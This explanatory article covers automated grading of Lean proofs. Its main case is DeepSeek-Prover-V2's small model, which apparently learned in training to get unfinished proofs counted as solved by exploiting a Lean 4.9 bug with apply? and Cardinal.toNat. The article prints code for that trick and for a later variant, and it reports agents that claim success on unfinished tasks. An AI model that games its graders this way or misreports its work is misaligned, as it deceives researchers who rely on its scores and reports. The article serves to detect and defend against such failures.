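| Exit code of `lake build` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Usually caught, but not `ghost` in Lean 4.9 |
| Lean's messages, or server flags based on them | Caught unless the warning is off | Usually caught | Caught only at the lemma | Usually caught, but not `ghost` in Lean 4.9 |
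| Axiom check, standard three only | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught if "unknown constant" counts as a failure |
| Looking up the theorem's name | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Comparing the statement, with no axiom check | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| lean4checker | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Lean autograder or SafeVerify | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| comparator | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

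A careful axiom check would be enough if it worked as intended, as the table assumes, but in Lean 4.19 it didn't. The check correctly flagged `ghost`, even though Lean's messages gave no sign of trouble. It found nothing wrong with `blank`, although the messages contained an error. Zhu's stopgap was to require both a build without errors and a clean list of axioms, which handles both cases, but Zhu was not confident that it would handle the next one.

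The two checks also have to run on the right theorem. If a model proves 2 = 2 instead of √2 = 2, its proof contains no placeholder, so the grader can catch the substitution only by comparing the proved statement with a trusted one.

### What Lean's developers recommend, and the cost

The Lean Language Reference recommends a series of increasingly strict checks. For everyday work by honest authors, the editor's check marks or a clean build are enough, along with `#print axioms` to find gaps in the theorems that a proof cites. The manual also recommends running lean4checker automatically whenever a project's code changes. If there is any chance that a proof is malicious, it recommends comparator with the `--paranoid` option, which checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

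The manual is less clear about how much of this an ordinary AI project needs. It counts unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious, which would mean using comparator on all of them. But it also says the extra steps should only be necessary in high-risk situations, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI". A laboratory scoring its own prover could reasonably conclude that it needs comparator or that it doesn't. If the laboratory only wants to catch placeholders, comparator does more than it needs.

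Comparator has become easier to set up because Lean now comes with five kernels it can use. But someone still has to write the challenge file and make sure that everything it imports is trustworthy, and the sandbox has to be secure. Even then, comparator can't check whether the official statement matches what its author meant.

Axiom's hosted version of *comparator* is slower and more thorough than *verify proof*, according to its documentation. In early 2026 it worked only with Lean 4.21, and the documentation's example allows 4 gigabytes of memory and two minutes per request. *verify proof* is faster because it trusts Lean to behave correctly. According to AXLE, a "sufficiently creative adversary" could exploit this trust, but there are no plans to change it because slower tools already cover that case.

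Reports from people who rechecked the miniF2F solutions from Ren and colleagues give some idea of the time and memory required. GasStationManager had to adapt SafeVerify to Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek had used, then ran it overnight on just over 400 proofs. One correct proof needed about 18 gigabytes of memory, so it failed to finish at first and passed only on a machine with more memory. When Rute asked how hard it would be to run the autograder on all the proofs, Morrison declined to do it but guessed it would take an afternoon.

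Upgrading to a newer version of Lean can break existing proofs. When another user tried the same solutions on Lean 4.19, 73 of them failed. Most failed because theorems in the library had been renamed, which is unrelated to whether the original proofs were right. A project with many old proofs therefore has a reason to stay on an old version despite its bugs.

In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, Rute replied to GasStationManager (2025) by suggesting fast checks during training and slower ones for final results such as benchmark scores. The slow checker would also run occasionally on a sample of training proofs, to see whether the fast one was letting bad proofs through. This seems sensible, though a model could still learn from bad proofs for a long time between samples.

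### Language models as judges

A language model could also read the proof and give an opinion, as a human referee would. FormalRewardBench, the May 2026 benchmark from Ulusan and colleagues, tests how well this works. Its 250 pairs of proofs are based on miniF2F problems, with 50 pairs for each of five types of error:

- a single small change to a correct proof, such as swapping two assumptions
- a wrong proof with comments that defend the faulty reasoning
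- Python code where the Lean proof should be
- a typical mistake, such as using a tactic incorrectly
- a long and sophisticated-looking proof that is wrong

When models had to pick the correct proof from a pair shown in both orders, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 59.8%. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and all the specialised Lean provers did worse than that. The best of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of Gödel-Prover, scored 24.4%. The small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 9.4%, mainly because it nearly always chose the first proof. It was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second.

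When the models scored each proof separately instead, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct proof a higher score in 70.1% of pairs. That is better, but still far too unreliable to replace Lean.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to judge answers, caught the Python code every time but only 2% of the long wrong proofs. Claude Opus 4.5's rates varied less, from 46% on the small changes to 72% on the Python code. The paper's text reports scores of 94–100% on Python for most of the leading general-purpose models, but its table gives 38%, 56% and 72% for the three it lists.

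None of the five types is a placeholder. Except for the Python code, every incorrect proof in the benchmark had to fail Lean's check, and a proof that ends in `sorry` only gets a warning. The scores therefore don't measure how well a model would spot an unfinished proof, which should be easier when the word or tactic is visible.

GasStationManager tried this informally in May 2025 with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both models read DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof and identified the `apply?` line. Both also rejected a correct proof, the one that needed so much memory, because they couldn't follow its chain of tactics. The test covered only a handful of proofs and two models that are now old, so the error rates mean little.

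The `apply?` line was supposed to prove the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, which raises the product of m numbers to the power 1/m. Zhu noticed that the proof divides 1 by m as natural numbers, so Lean rounds the result down. For two numbers the power is therefore 0, and the right-hand side is always 1. If both numbers are 0, the claim becomes 0 ≥ 1, so no tactic could have proved it. When GasStationManager later asked the models to check the intermediate claims one by one, with sample values and informal proofs, the models confirmed all of them. They had presumably checked the familiar inequality instead of the one in the file.

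## How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had unfinished proofs counted as solved

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the accompanying preprint, Ren and colleagues reported that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. These are Lean versions of problems from the Putnam, an annual mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. George Tsoukalas, who keeps the benchmark's leaderboard, called 49 a huge improvement over previous bests.

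The small model solved 13 problems that the large model couldn't, bringing DeepSeek's total to 62. Ren and colleagues called this unexpected and discussed it under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". In reinforcement learning, a model writes many proofs, and training makes it more likely to write proofs like those that passed the check.

Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model's proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two items from mathlib that the large model did not use. Cardinals measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones, and `Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal to a natural number. Ren and colleagues suggested that this technique helped the small model with problems that need delicate handling of cardinals.

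Within two days, readers on the Lean forum had worked out that it was a way of getting an unfinished proof past DeepSeek's grader.

### An odd pattern in the scores

In hindsight, there was already a hint in the published scores. Both models can either write out their reasoning before the proof or go straight to the proof. These are the small model's best scores in each mode, as Ren and colleagues reported them:

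| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test half | 8,192 | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| ProofNet, test half | 1,024 | 29.6% | 24.7% |
| ProverBench | 512 | 51.7% | 49.5% |
| CombiBench | 16 | 10 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| PutnamBench | 1,024 | 11 of 658 | 23 of 658 |

Reasoning helped on every benchmark except PutnamBench, where the small model solved twice as many problems without it. Without reasoning, the small model also beat the large one there, by 23 problems to 16, but lost to it on ProofNet, which also has university-level problems.

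The 13 extra problems apparently all came from the mode without reasoning. Subtracting them from 23 leaves 10, about as many as the small model solved with reasoning, so the anomaly would disappear if none of the 13 proofs were real. This is only suggestive, since some of them could be genuine, but it is a good reason to check the proofs closely.

### The two printed proofs

Ren and colleagues printed two of the small model's proofs in an appendix. The first is for problem A4 from 2005, which concerns an n × n grid of numbers, each 1 or −1. Any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0. The problem is to show that if there are a rows and b columns whose shared entries are all 1s, then ab is at most n.

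A genuine proof is short and starts by adding up the a chosen rows. The squares of the entries in each row sum to n, and the rows are orthogonal, so the squares of the entries in the total sum to a·n. The total's entry in each of the b chosen columns is a, so those columns contribute a²b to that sum. Therefore a²b ≤ a·n, and dividing by a gives ab ≤ n.

The model's proof contains nothing like this. Its core, slightly condensed, is:

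```lean
calc
  a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp
  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
  _ = n := by simp
```

The first line converts ab to a cardinal and back, which changes nothing, and the last line does the same for n. The middle line is the original problem again, and `apply?` closes it with a placeholder. No step uses the orthogonal rows. Without them the claim is false, since a, b and n could all be 2.

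The second proof is for problem B4 from 2007, which asks for the number of pairs of real polynomials P and Q such that P² + Q² = X²ⁿ + 1 and P has the higher degree. The answer is 2ⁿ⁺¹. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reprints this proof alongside the first. The proof contains no argument about polynomials. It states the answer several times in nested `have` steps, rewrites one of these statements in terms of cardinals, and then calls `apply?`.

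### What the forum readers worked out

On 1 May, Wang Jingting raised the two examples in a Zulip thread about Ren and colleagues' model. Wang had run the small model and was impressed by it, but pointed out that both proofs used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute agreed that they looked wrong and wondered whether the fault was in the benchmark or in DeepSeek's proof checking.

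A clear answer took until the next morning, partly because people kept getting different results. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek had used, and reported that they were incomplete. Auguste Poiroux then checked all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs with a tool that reads Lean's messages, found no problems, and concluded that DeepSeek had probably made a mistake in the appendix. But Monticone had found an `apply?` in one of those miniF2F proofs too. Poiroux had misread it as `exact?`, a similar tactic, and the tool hadn't reported any placeholder.

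Rute then announced that an AI agent had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean, and that even `#print axioms` would have shown nothing suspicious. The claim about `#print axioms` was wrong, because in Lean 4.9 the command reports that the theorem doesn't exist. The mistake came from the separate fault in Lean 4.19 that Zhu had just run into while examining the same miniF2F proof. Rute later apologised for being "too sensationalist".

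Zhu made the opposite mistake, at first thinking that Lean was fine, that the problem was in DeepSeek's own software, and that one proof had triggered both faults by "complete coincidence". Zhu guessed that `apply?` had printed so many suggestions that the `sorry` warning fell beyond some limit on the number of messages. Poiroux wondered whether the model had learned to use `apply?` to flood the log and hide its errors.

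The 500-message limit that Zhu had in mind belongs to the code editor. Poiroux checked the REPL, a program that passes code to Lean and returns the messages, and found that it returned all of them. The theory was reasonable, since `apply?` produced about 800 lines of output on the miniF2F proof, but a short example that Zhu posted later produced only 23 suggestions and still gave no warning.

Poiroux first said that upgrading Lean would have helped, because newer versions show the missing warning, but then withdrew this. Later that night, Poiroux found that the claim had been right, at least for the miniF2F proof, where the warning appeared in Lean 4.18 but not in Lean 4.9.

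On 2 May, Zhu ran the miniF2F proof in a fresh Lean 4.9 project, without the REPL, and the warning was still missing, which showed that the fault was in Lean itself. Zhu then realised that `Cardinal.toNat` in the Putnam proof played the same role as `Type*` in the miniF2F proof, and withdrew much of the previous day's argument.

Zhu now suspected that the small model had discovered the fault during training, because it used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue" in a problem about a grid of numbers. The preprint notes that the small model used it frequently, which makes this more likely, as one accidental success would not lead to frequent use. Zhu still thought the model had discovered a skill, but one that exploited a bug in its environment.

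The evidence is weaker for the second Putnam proof than for the first. Zhu thought it used the same trick, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat it that way, but Zhu couldn't get the printed version to run because of an indentation problem, which might just be a copying error in the preprint.

### Why Lean 4.9 reported success

The trick works only when a proof combines `apply?` with this use of `Cardinal.toNat`. In Lean 4.9, a proof of `False` consisting only of `apply?` gives the usual `sorry` warning, and a proof that uses `Cardinal.toNat` in this way with an ordinary `sorry` gives an error. This explains why the first Putnam proof wouldn't compile if `sorry` replaced `apply?`, which had puzzled Monticone. It also explains why the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere, which had surprised Rute because the tactic can apparently prove anything.

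The second ingredient is a universe level that the theorem's statement doesn't mention, as in Morrison's `ghost` example. Mathlib has a separate type of cardinals for each universe level. The model's proof converts a natural number to a cardinal and back without specifying the level, and the theorem's statement doesn't determine it either. Writing `Type*` inside a proof causes the same problem.

As with `ghost`, the synthetic placeholder from `apply?` then hides the universe error, and Lean never adds the theorem to the environment. Zhu traced the missing `sorry` warning to the order of steps in Lean 4.9, which elaborates the proof, checks the universe levels, and then adds the theorem to the environment. Lean prints the warning only when it adds the theorem.

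To confirm that the synthetic placeholder was responsible, Zhu replaced `apply?` with `sorryAx` in a small example. Lean gave no message when the flag that marks a placeholder as synthetic was set to true, but it showed the error when the flag was set to false.

The only mistake was that `apply?` created its placeholder without logging an error. The kernel never received these proofs, so it did not check them incorrectly.

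### Which checks the proofs passed

The first Putnam proof gave no errors or warnings in Lean 4.9. The miniF2F proof gave no warnings about `sorry`, but it did give a few about tactics that never ran. DeepSeek's grader would have ignored those warnings, since many correct proofs cause them too.

Huajian Xin, a co-author of the preprint who had left the project before its final stages, said on the forum that the previous model's grader had relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should be using the same method. Xin hadn't seen `apply?` in any of the previous model's proofs.

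The code editor, `lake build` and lean4checker missed these proofs too, just as they missed `ghost`.

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) asked DeepSeek to recheck all its benchmark proofs, using tools including `#print axioms`, and to report any change in its scores. Rute called lean4checker generally the gold standard but acknowledged that it would not have caught these proofs on its own.

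Comparator, the strictest of the current tools, seems able to catch this fault, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not address it. Comparator requires every theorem in its challenge file to have a match in the submission, and Lean 4.9 would have left this theorem out.

### The two fixes

Lean's developers had already fixed the form of the fault that DeepSeek's proofs used. Zhu traced the change to Lean 4.13, which checks universe levels later and recovers better from errors. Lean now adds the theorem, with its placeholder, and prints the warning. The change wasn't specific to `apply?`, and Rute didn't know whether anyone had noticed the fault before.

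But `apply?` still created synthetic placeholders without logging an error, so Zhu looked for another error that it could hide, and found one that worked in the current version:

```lean
partial def g :
  have : False := by apply?
  False := g
```

Lean should reject this because `partial` is only for functions and `g` is not one. It should also warn about `sorry`, but it did neither. This variant looks less useful to a prover because the placeholder is in the statement, which graders normally supply. The change to `apply?` in Lean 4.20 fixed it.

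Lean 4.20 fixed the cause of the fault, but Lean 4.13 would already have given a warning for the proofs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues reprint. They credit Lean 4.20 with the whole fix.

### How many proofs were affected

DeepSeek had published 439 proofs for miniF2F's 488 problems, and one of them was unfinished. A forum user, Deming Xu, ran `#print axioms` on all 439 in Lean 4.9, and only two failed. One was the proof with `apply?`, and the other was the correct proof that also ran out of memory under SafeVerify.

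The faulty proof was for a problem in the validation half of miniF2F, which DeepSeek also used in training. Removing it lowers the score there from 222 to 221 out of 244. The headline result of 88.9% is for the test half, so it doesn't change.

PutnamBench took longer because DeepSeek hadn't published those proofs. Meanwhile, InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, relaying suggestions that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" and used an implicit `sorry`. On 6 May, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was about to give a talk in Oxford, asked the forum for an accurate number. He told the audience that official confirmation was still pending. Rute expected the final number to be close to 49, since the two bad examples were from the small model and the 49 were from the large one.

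Rute was right. Tsoukalas received the 49 proofs from DeepSeek, ran SafeVerify on them and reported on 3 June that all had passed. Two of the 49 problems had mistakes in their Lean statements that made them much too easy. DeepSeek tried again with the corrected statements, and the official score became 47 out of 657, still a record by a wide margin.

This check didn't cover the small model's 13 extra problems. At least one of the two printed proofs is fake, and very probably both are, but nobody has established how many of the others were real. Running the small model again wouldn't settle this, because it writes different proofs each time. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for building provers, also suggests that the trick might explain why the small model beat the large one on problems involving cardinals. The tool bans `apply?` by default to prevent the trick.

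DeepSeek corrected its account in July 2025 by revising the preprint. The original version, which still circulates, presents the cardinal technique as a skill the model discovered. According to GasStationManager, who compared the two versions in the thread on Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek acknowledges in the revision that the small model used the Lean bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and adds that the large model's outputs show no such behaviour. DeepSeek has not given a more exact count. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) also credits DeepSeek with reporting the exploit. Xin, the only DeepSeek researcher to join the forum discussion, said that the team rarely talks to the public directly.

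The revision came with a new set of miniF2F proofs that left out the faulty one. In the table of problems solved by the large model, the score for the relevant category fell from 18 out of 18 to 17. In a later audit, *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu found 438 DeepSeek proofs for miniF2F, one fewer than in the original release, and all of them passed an axiom check.

GasStationManager took the change in the table as evidence that the large model had written the faulty proof, which would mean that the model had used the trick at least once, contrary to the revision. But according to the original preprint, Ren and colleagues collected the validation results during training, using DeepSeek-V3 to write proof sketches and a 7-billion-parameter prover to fill them in. They ran the finished large model only on the remaining problems, and it solved two more, both in a different category.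 So the faulty proof may have come from a small model, unless DeepSeek generated the published proofs separately.

### The argument over blame

The first dispute was over what to call the problem. Rute's announcement on 1 May originally called it a soundness bug, in bold type. Patrick Massot told Rute to remove the sentence and stick to facts, since the kernel had done nothing wrong. Rute changed the term to "bug". Massot thought the main fault was in an AI pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof.

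Rute thought this was too lenient on Lean. People already knew that a determined person could make Lean display a bad proof as good, but Rute estimated that 99% of users never run an external checker. A student could have used the same trick to cheat on homework. Another forum member, Luigi Massacci, doubted the figure. He argued that anyone who uses Lean directly soon learns about problems like this, while people who only run it through other software may not.

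Kim Morrison sided with Massot the next day, as the mechanism was becoming clear. Morrison agreed that it was "certainly a bad user interface bug", but considered graders responsible for checking that the theorem exists, as they would have to do anyway for a file that redefines `theorem`.

Zhu accepted that the kernel treats the two cases the same, but thought they were different for anyone reading the file. A file that redefines `theorem` looks suspicious, whereas DeepSeek's Putnam proof uses only standard tactics, looks innocuous and passes the automatic tests that Lean projects normally rely on. Rute similarly doubted that many people had suspected that ordinary tactics could defeat so many of the standard checks at once. Rute wanted a full post-mortem and wanted Lean to provide a robust, easy-to-use grader, because otherwise people would be too lazy to use one.

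Rute and Zhu disagreed about what the model had exploited. Rute pointed out that DeepSeek's model had only interacted with the REPL, so in practice it had exploited the REPL. Zhu replied that the root cause was still in Lean, since the REPL had only passed on the messages it received.

Massot and Morrison have the stronger case about DeepSeek's scores. Adding `#print axioms` to the end of each file and requiring proper output would have exposed all the known bad proofs. Eric Wieser suggested lean4checker plus an axiom check as soon as he heard about the problem, and that would have worked too. DeepSeek also printed two of the proofs in its preprint as examples of a new skill, so anyone who knew what `apply?` does could have caught the problem by reading them carefully.

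But Rute and Zhu were right that the advice wasn't as settled as it sounded. The tool that Rute called the gold standard misses these proofs. `#print axioms` catches them in Lean 4.9, but it was broken in the version current at the time. Zhu noted that people usually rely on that command when they announce that a formal proof is correct, and expect it to work. When one forum user recommended the command as a simple way to detect the bad proofs, Rute objected that there was still no tested method that everyone agreed on. Xin thought that people who train models would have to work with the Lean community on unexpected behaviour like this.

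DeepSeek's choice of Lean version also mattered, because a newer one would have shown the missing warning. Lean 4.9 was about ten months old when the preprint came out, and one forum member asked why anybody was still using it. Poiroux thought DeepSeek had probably built its tools and datasets around its own copies of mathlib and the REPL, which made upgrading awkward. Ren and colleagues had even left out the PutnamBench problems that didn't work in Lean 4.9. DeepSeek had no particular reason to expect this difference between versions, since nobody had publicly connected `apply?` with missing errors until its model's proofs turned up.

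## How often audits find placeholders in accepted proofs

DeepSeek never published most of its small model's PutnamBench proofs, but the model is public, so anyone can run it on the same benchmark and check the proofs it produces. Vamshi and Yang did this in August 2026, in a paper mostly about a new search method. Their counts are the most useful published evidence on how often a prover gets unfinished proofs accepted.

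### The August 2026 audit

The paper compares two ways of using a prover. With plain sampling, the model writes 32 or 128 separate proofs for each problem. With tree search, the model first suggests possible next steps in plain English and rates them, then writes complete proofs that follow those plans. Both methods are allowed the same number of proof attempts. At 32 attempts, the search runs four rounds, adds four new steps in each round and writes two proofs for each step. A problem counts as solved if the Kimina Lean Server accepts at least one proof.

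Vamshi and Yang tested three provers: the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an 8-billion-parameter Gödel-Prover and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover. The benchmarks were miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics collections, LeanPhysBench at college level and PhysLeandata at graduate level.

They then added `#print axioms` to every proof the server had accepted and ran Lean again. If the list of axioms included `sorryAx`, they rejected the proof. If the proof also contained a pattern known from DeepSeek's preprint, such as `apply?` or the cardinal lemmas, they deleted that part and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled. Searching only for the known patterns would have been quicker, but it would have missed any placeholder introduced in another way.

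These are the results for DeepSeek's model on the 659 problems in PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Counted as solved | Left after the audit | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 | 43% |

Across the four runs, 42 of 102 apparent solutions were unfinished, although some of these are probably the same problems solved more than once.

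That is enough to reverse a comparison between models. With tree search, DeepSeek's model seemed to beat Gödel-Prover by 27 problems to 26 at 32 attempts, and by 44 to 36 at 128. After the audit, it trailed 16 to 26 at 32 attempts and 25 to 36 at 128.

At 128 attempts, tree search found about two and a half times as many solutions as plain sampling, both real (25 versus 10) and unfinished (19 versus 8). Increasing plain sampling from 32 to 128 attempts added only one real solution and four unfinished ones.

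The numbers are too small for finer comparisons. Each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, whereas the miniF2F results are averages over five. The 31% is four problems out of 13, and one more unfinished proof would have made it 38%. Vamshi and Yang explicitly decline to attribute the counts to the search procedure, which seems right. It is safer to conclude that a large share of this model's accepted PutnamBench proofs were unfinished, whichever method produced them.

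None of the accepted proofs from Gödel-Prover or Kimina-Prover depended on `sorryAx`. This result is meaningful for Gödel-Prover because it covers up to 36 problems in one run on PutnamBench, the only benchmark where the placeholder problem appeared. The paper doesn't list PutnamBench scores for Kimina-Prover, so its result on that benchmark is harder to assess.

DeepSeek's model also had no unfinished proofs accepted outside PutnamBench. On PhysLeandata, it produced the suspicious patterns for only one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model lacks the knowledge of physics definitions needed to write the surrounding proof. That could explain the results on the physics benchmarks, but not on miniF2F, where the model solved at least 75% of the problems and had no unfinished proofs accepted. The audit doesn't show why PutnamBench is different.

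### Why the server accepted these proofs

The fault that DeepSeek's model exploited in Lean 4.9 should not have helped it here. Lean's developers had fixed that form of the fault in Lean 4.13, and Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15. Kim Morrison tested the `ghost` example on the same version in the forum thread that Zhu started, and Lean printed the usual `sorry` warning. A grader that read Lean's warnings should have rejected the proofs.

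The Kimina Lean Server can also detect placeholders, as it did when Marco Dos Santos ran it on a proof from Ren and colleagues.

In Lean 4.15, `apply?` still closes a goal with a placeholder, as its developers intended. Vamshi and Yang write that the old behaviour persists, but their results suggest that this is the only part that does. In the Lean 4.9 fault, Lean never adds the theorem to the environment, so `#print axioms` reports that the theorem doesn't exist. In the audit, the command found every theorem they excluded and listed `sorryAx` among its axioms, so Lean had added these theorems in the normal way.

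The one faulty proof printed in full supports the same conclusion. It is for problem B5 from the 1997 Putnam, which is to show that a tower of n twos (for three twos, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2) and a tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n.

The model's proof uses induction, and the base case, n = 2, is easy. The next step is much harder, because the number being divided by changes from k to k + 1, so knowing the answer for k doesn't immediately help. The model tries several tactics there, each wrapped in `try`, which tells Lean to carry on if the tactic fails. The last of them is:

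```lean
(try { apply? })
```

The rest of the proof mostly carries this "result" through to the theorem. It contains no cardinals or other obvious source of the stray universe level that the Lean 4.9 fault requires. Without that stray level, `apply?` gives a warning even in Lean 4.9. This looks like an ordinary unfinished proof with `apply?` left in it, and a grader that checked for warnings should have rejected it.

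The implementation details don't establish what happened, because they don't specify whether anything read Lean's warnings. They include the exact versions of Lean, mathlib and the server, the sampling settings and the prompts, but they describe the check only briefly, as a search for `sorry` declarations, and elsewhere as a "sorry-token scan" or a "source-level" scan.

The most likely explanation is that the scan only looked for the word `sorry` in the submitted text, which would miss `apply?`. The experiment's code might also have used the server flag that permits `sorry`, or the server's newer version, 2.0.0, might report placeholders differently from the one Dos Santos ran.

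If the scan only searched the text, the percentages measure how often this model leaves a placeholder in its proofs when the grader can't detect it. A grader that checked Lean's warnings would probably have rejected all 42, so the audit doesn't show the model defeating a good checker. The percentages are still useful because Vamshi and Yang call this kind of scan standard, and other people may be relying on it. But they are weak evidence that the original exploit works in newer versions of Lean.

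The audit removes a proof only if Lean lists `sorryAx`, and the paper doesn't say what happens if Lean prints an error instead of a list. The bug that made `#print axioms` miss the `sorry` in `blank` doesn't affect this audit, because it appeared after Lean 4.18.

### Other accepted proofs

The rates are much lower in DeepSeek's own releases. One of its 439 published miniF2F proofs (about 0.2%) was unfinished, and all 49 of the large model's PutnamBench proofs were complete. The 41% rate applies to the small model on a hard benchmark and isn't typical of DeepSeek's provers in general.

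*OEIS Open* is a benchmark of conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The benchmark originally used SafeVerify to check proofs, but *OEIS Open* (2026) also describes using comparator to recheck everything that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 submitted for 492 of the conjectures. The two tools agreed on every accepted solution except submissions to five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

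This is reassuring about the accepted proofs, but both tools reject `sorryAx`, so the comparison couldn't reveal much about placeholders unless SafeVerify had a serious bug. It also doesn't measure how often Claude submitted unfinished proofs that were rejected.

The highest rate of bad proofs comes from a forum post, *Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025), which described a model in training that reached 99.83% on miniF2F, with every proof using the same bug. In the post's example, a competition problem about complex numbers, the first line of the proof discards the problem. The rest is a supposed proof that 2 is less than 2, ending with the tactics `bound` and `positivity`. Lean's editor then showed "No Goals". The same lines would presumably work on any problem.

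This is a serious failure of a grader, but it may not involve a placeholder. The proof's text contains no `sorry`, and the example doesn't show whether a tactic inserted one. It shouldn't be included in a count of placeholders without an axiom check.

Placeholders can come from the benchmark as well as from the model. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran an automatic check for axioms and `sorry` on 13 versions of five benchmarks. It flagged 199 cases, all of them in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own set of 325 problems. The total doesn't separate axioms from `sorry`, so the number of placeholders could be much smaller.

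They also warn about the common practice of stating each unsolved problem as a theorem with `sorry` for its proof. Lean adds such a theorem to the environment, so a model could "solve" the problem by citing it. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which lets Lean check that the statement is well-formed without making it available to later proofs. An axiom check would also catch a proof that cites the `sorry` theorem.

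### Why most projects report no rate

Most of the newer projects reject proofs with placeholders before they count anything as solved. This is good practice, but it means their published scores don't measure how often models submit placeholders.

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs on an open-weight DeepSeek model. Users submit a Lean file with `sorry` wherever they want a proof, and the service returns a completed file only after it passes comparator.

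The service proved 1,896 of 2,012 benchmark entries (94.2%), 1,679 on the first attempt and 217 after at least one restart. Some failed attempts may have ended with a placeholder that comparator rejected, and others may have ended without the model submitting anything. Ganguly and colleagues don't give separate numbers, but they make the recorded runs available on request, including the model's reasoning and proof files, so someone could count each kind of failure.

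*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also uses comparator to reject placeholders. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) treats Lean's `sorry` warnings as failures and names `apply?` as a tactic that can leave a hole. Neither reports how many submissions failed because of placeholders.

Benchmark developers have no strong reason to publish how many proofs contain placeholders, since an unfinished proof counts as an unsolved problem. But this means the score is the same whether a model reported that it was stuck or presented a placeholder as a proof.

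### Placeholders that nobody hides

A count of `sorry` in model-written Lean would be misleading, because many placeholders are deliberate. A placeholder is a problem when somebody counts the proof as finished. DeepSeek's small model only wrote files, without separately stating whether they were complete, and the grader counted them as solved.

*SorryDB* (2026) is a benchmark built from openly unfinished proofs. Provers try to fill 1,000 `sorry` placeholders taken from real Lean projects. The file must still compile, the number of placeholders must fall by exactly one, and the goals of the remaining ones must stay the same. The last condition stops a model from filling one gap by making another bigger.

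An open gap can also help people find a mistake in the statement being proved. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes AI agents porting CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness, to Lean. When the automatic stage stopped, 471 proof obligations were still open, and an expert guided further agent sessions to finish them. The expert chose when to restart sessions and which files to work on, but supplied none of the proofs.

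One of these obligations, about the format of floating-point numbers, was impossible to prove because the translation into Lean had lost some of the original assumptions. The agents proved this with a counterexample that had a precision of 2 and a maximum exponent of 1. The project could then correct the statement, whereas a placeholder that passed as a proof would have hidden the error.

A falling `sorry` count isn't necessarily progress either. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize part of a famous result in quantum complexity theory, with the agents writing all 126,367 lines of Lean. The agents started with a skeleton full of `sorry` placeholders, and by 29 April only one was left, in the main theorem.

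The project still had 114 incomplete statements out of the 283 it tracked, although it looked almost finished. Some lemmas assumed a mathematical object that they were supposed to construct. Such a lemma compiles without `sorry`, but whoever uses it has to supply the missing object. When the team restored the intended statements in May, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, which was an improvement because the missing work was visible again. The agents closed the last placeholder on 23 May, and the final library uses only Lean's standard axioms.

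The number of proved theorems can also be a poor measure of how close a target theorem is to being proved. *ProofVMM* (2026) examines a contribution to Prove2Me, a public proving platform. The kernel had checked 21 supporting theorems, but the target theorem was still open and none of the 21 was on the path to proving it. Nothing suggests that the contributor meant to mislead anyone.

Some projects give models an explicit way to say that a proof is unfinished:

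- *LLM2Cert* (2026) lets a model answer `cannot_complete`, provided that it names a precise obstacle. It can also offer a counterexample, which the software checks separately. The software rejects an answer with `sorry` in it.
- In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents report PROVED, PARTIAL or FALSE. The project counts a correct statement with `sorry` as progress, and throws out a finished proof of the wrong statement.
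- *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software, grades a theorem that depends on `sorryAx` as "unfilled". A theorem that depends on some other forbidden axiom gets a different label.

Records like these could be used to measure how often a model admits failure and how often it submits a placeholder as a finished proof. The descriptions of these three projects explain the categories but don't give either rate.

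### General-purpose assistants

For general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, the evidence about undeclared placeholders is anecdotal. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which covers agents working in Rocq and Lean, says that they "sometimes try to cheat" and report success on unfinished tasks. It doesn't give a rate or say how many of the attempts involved placeholders.

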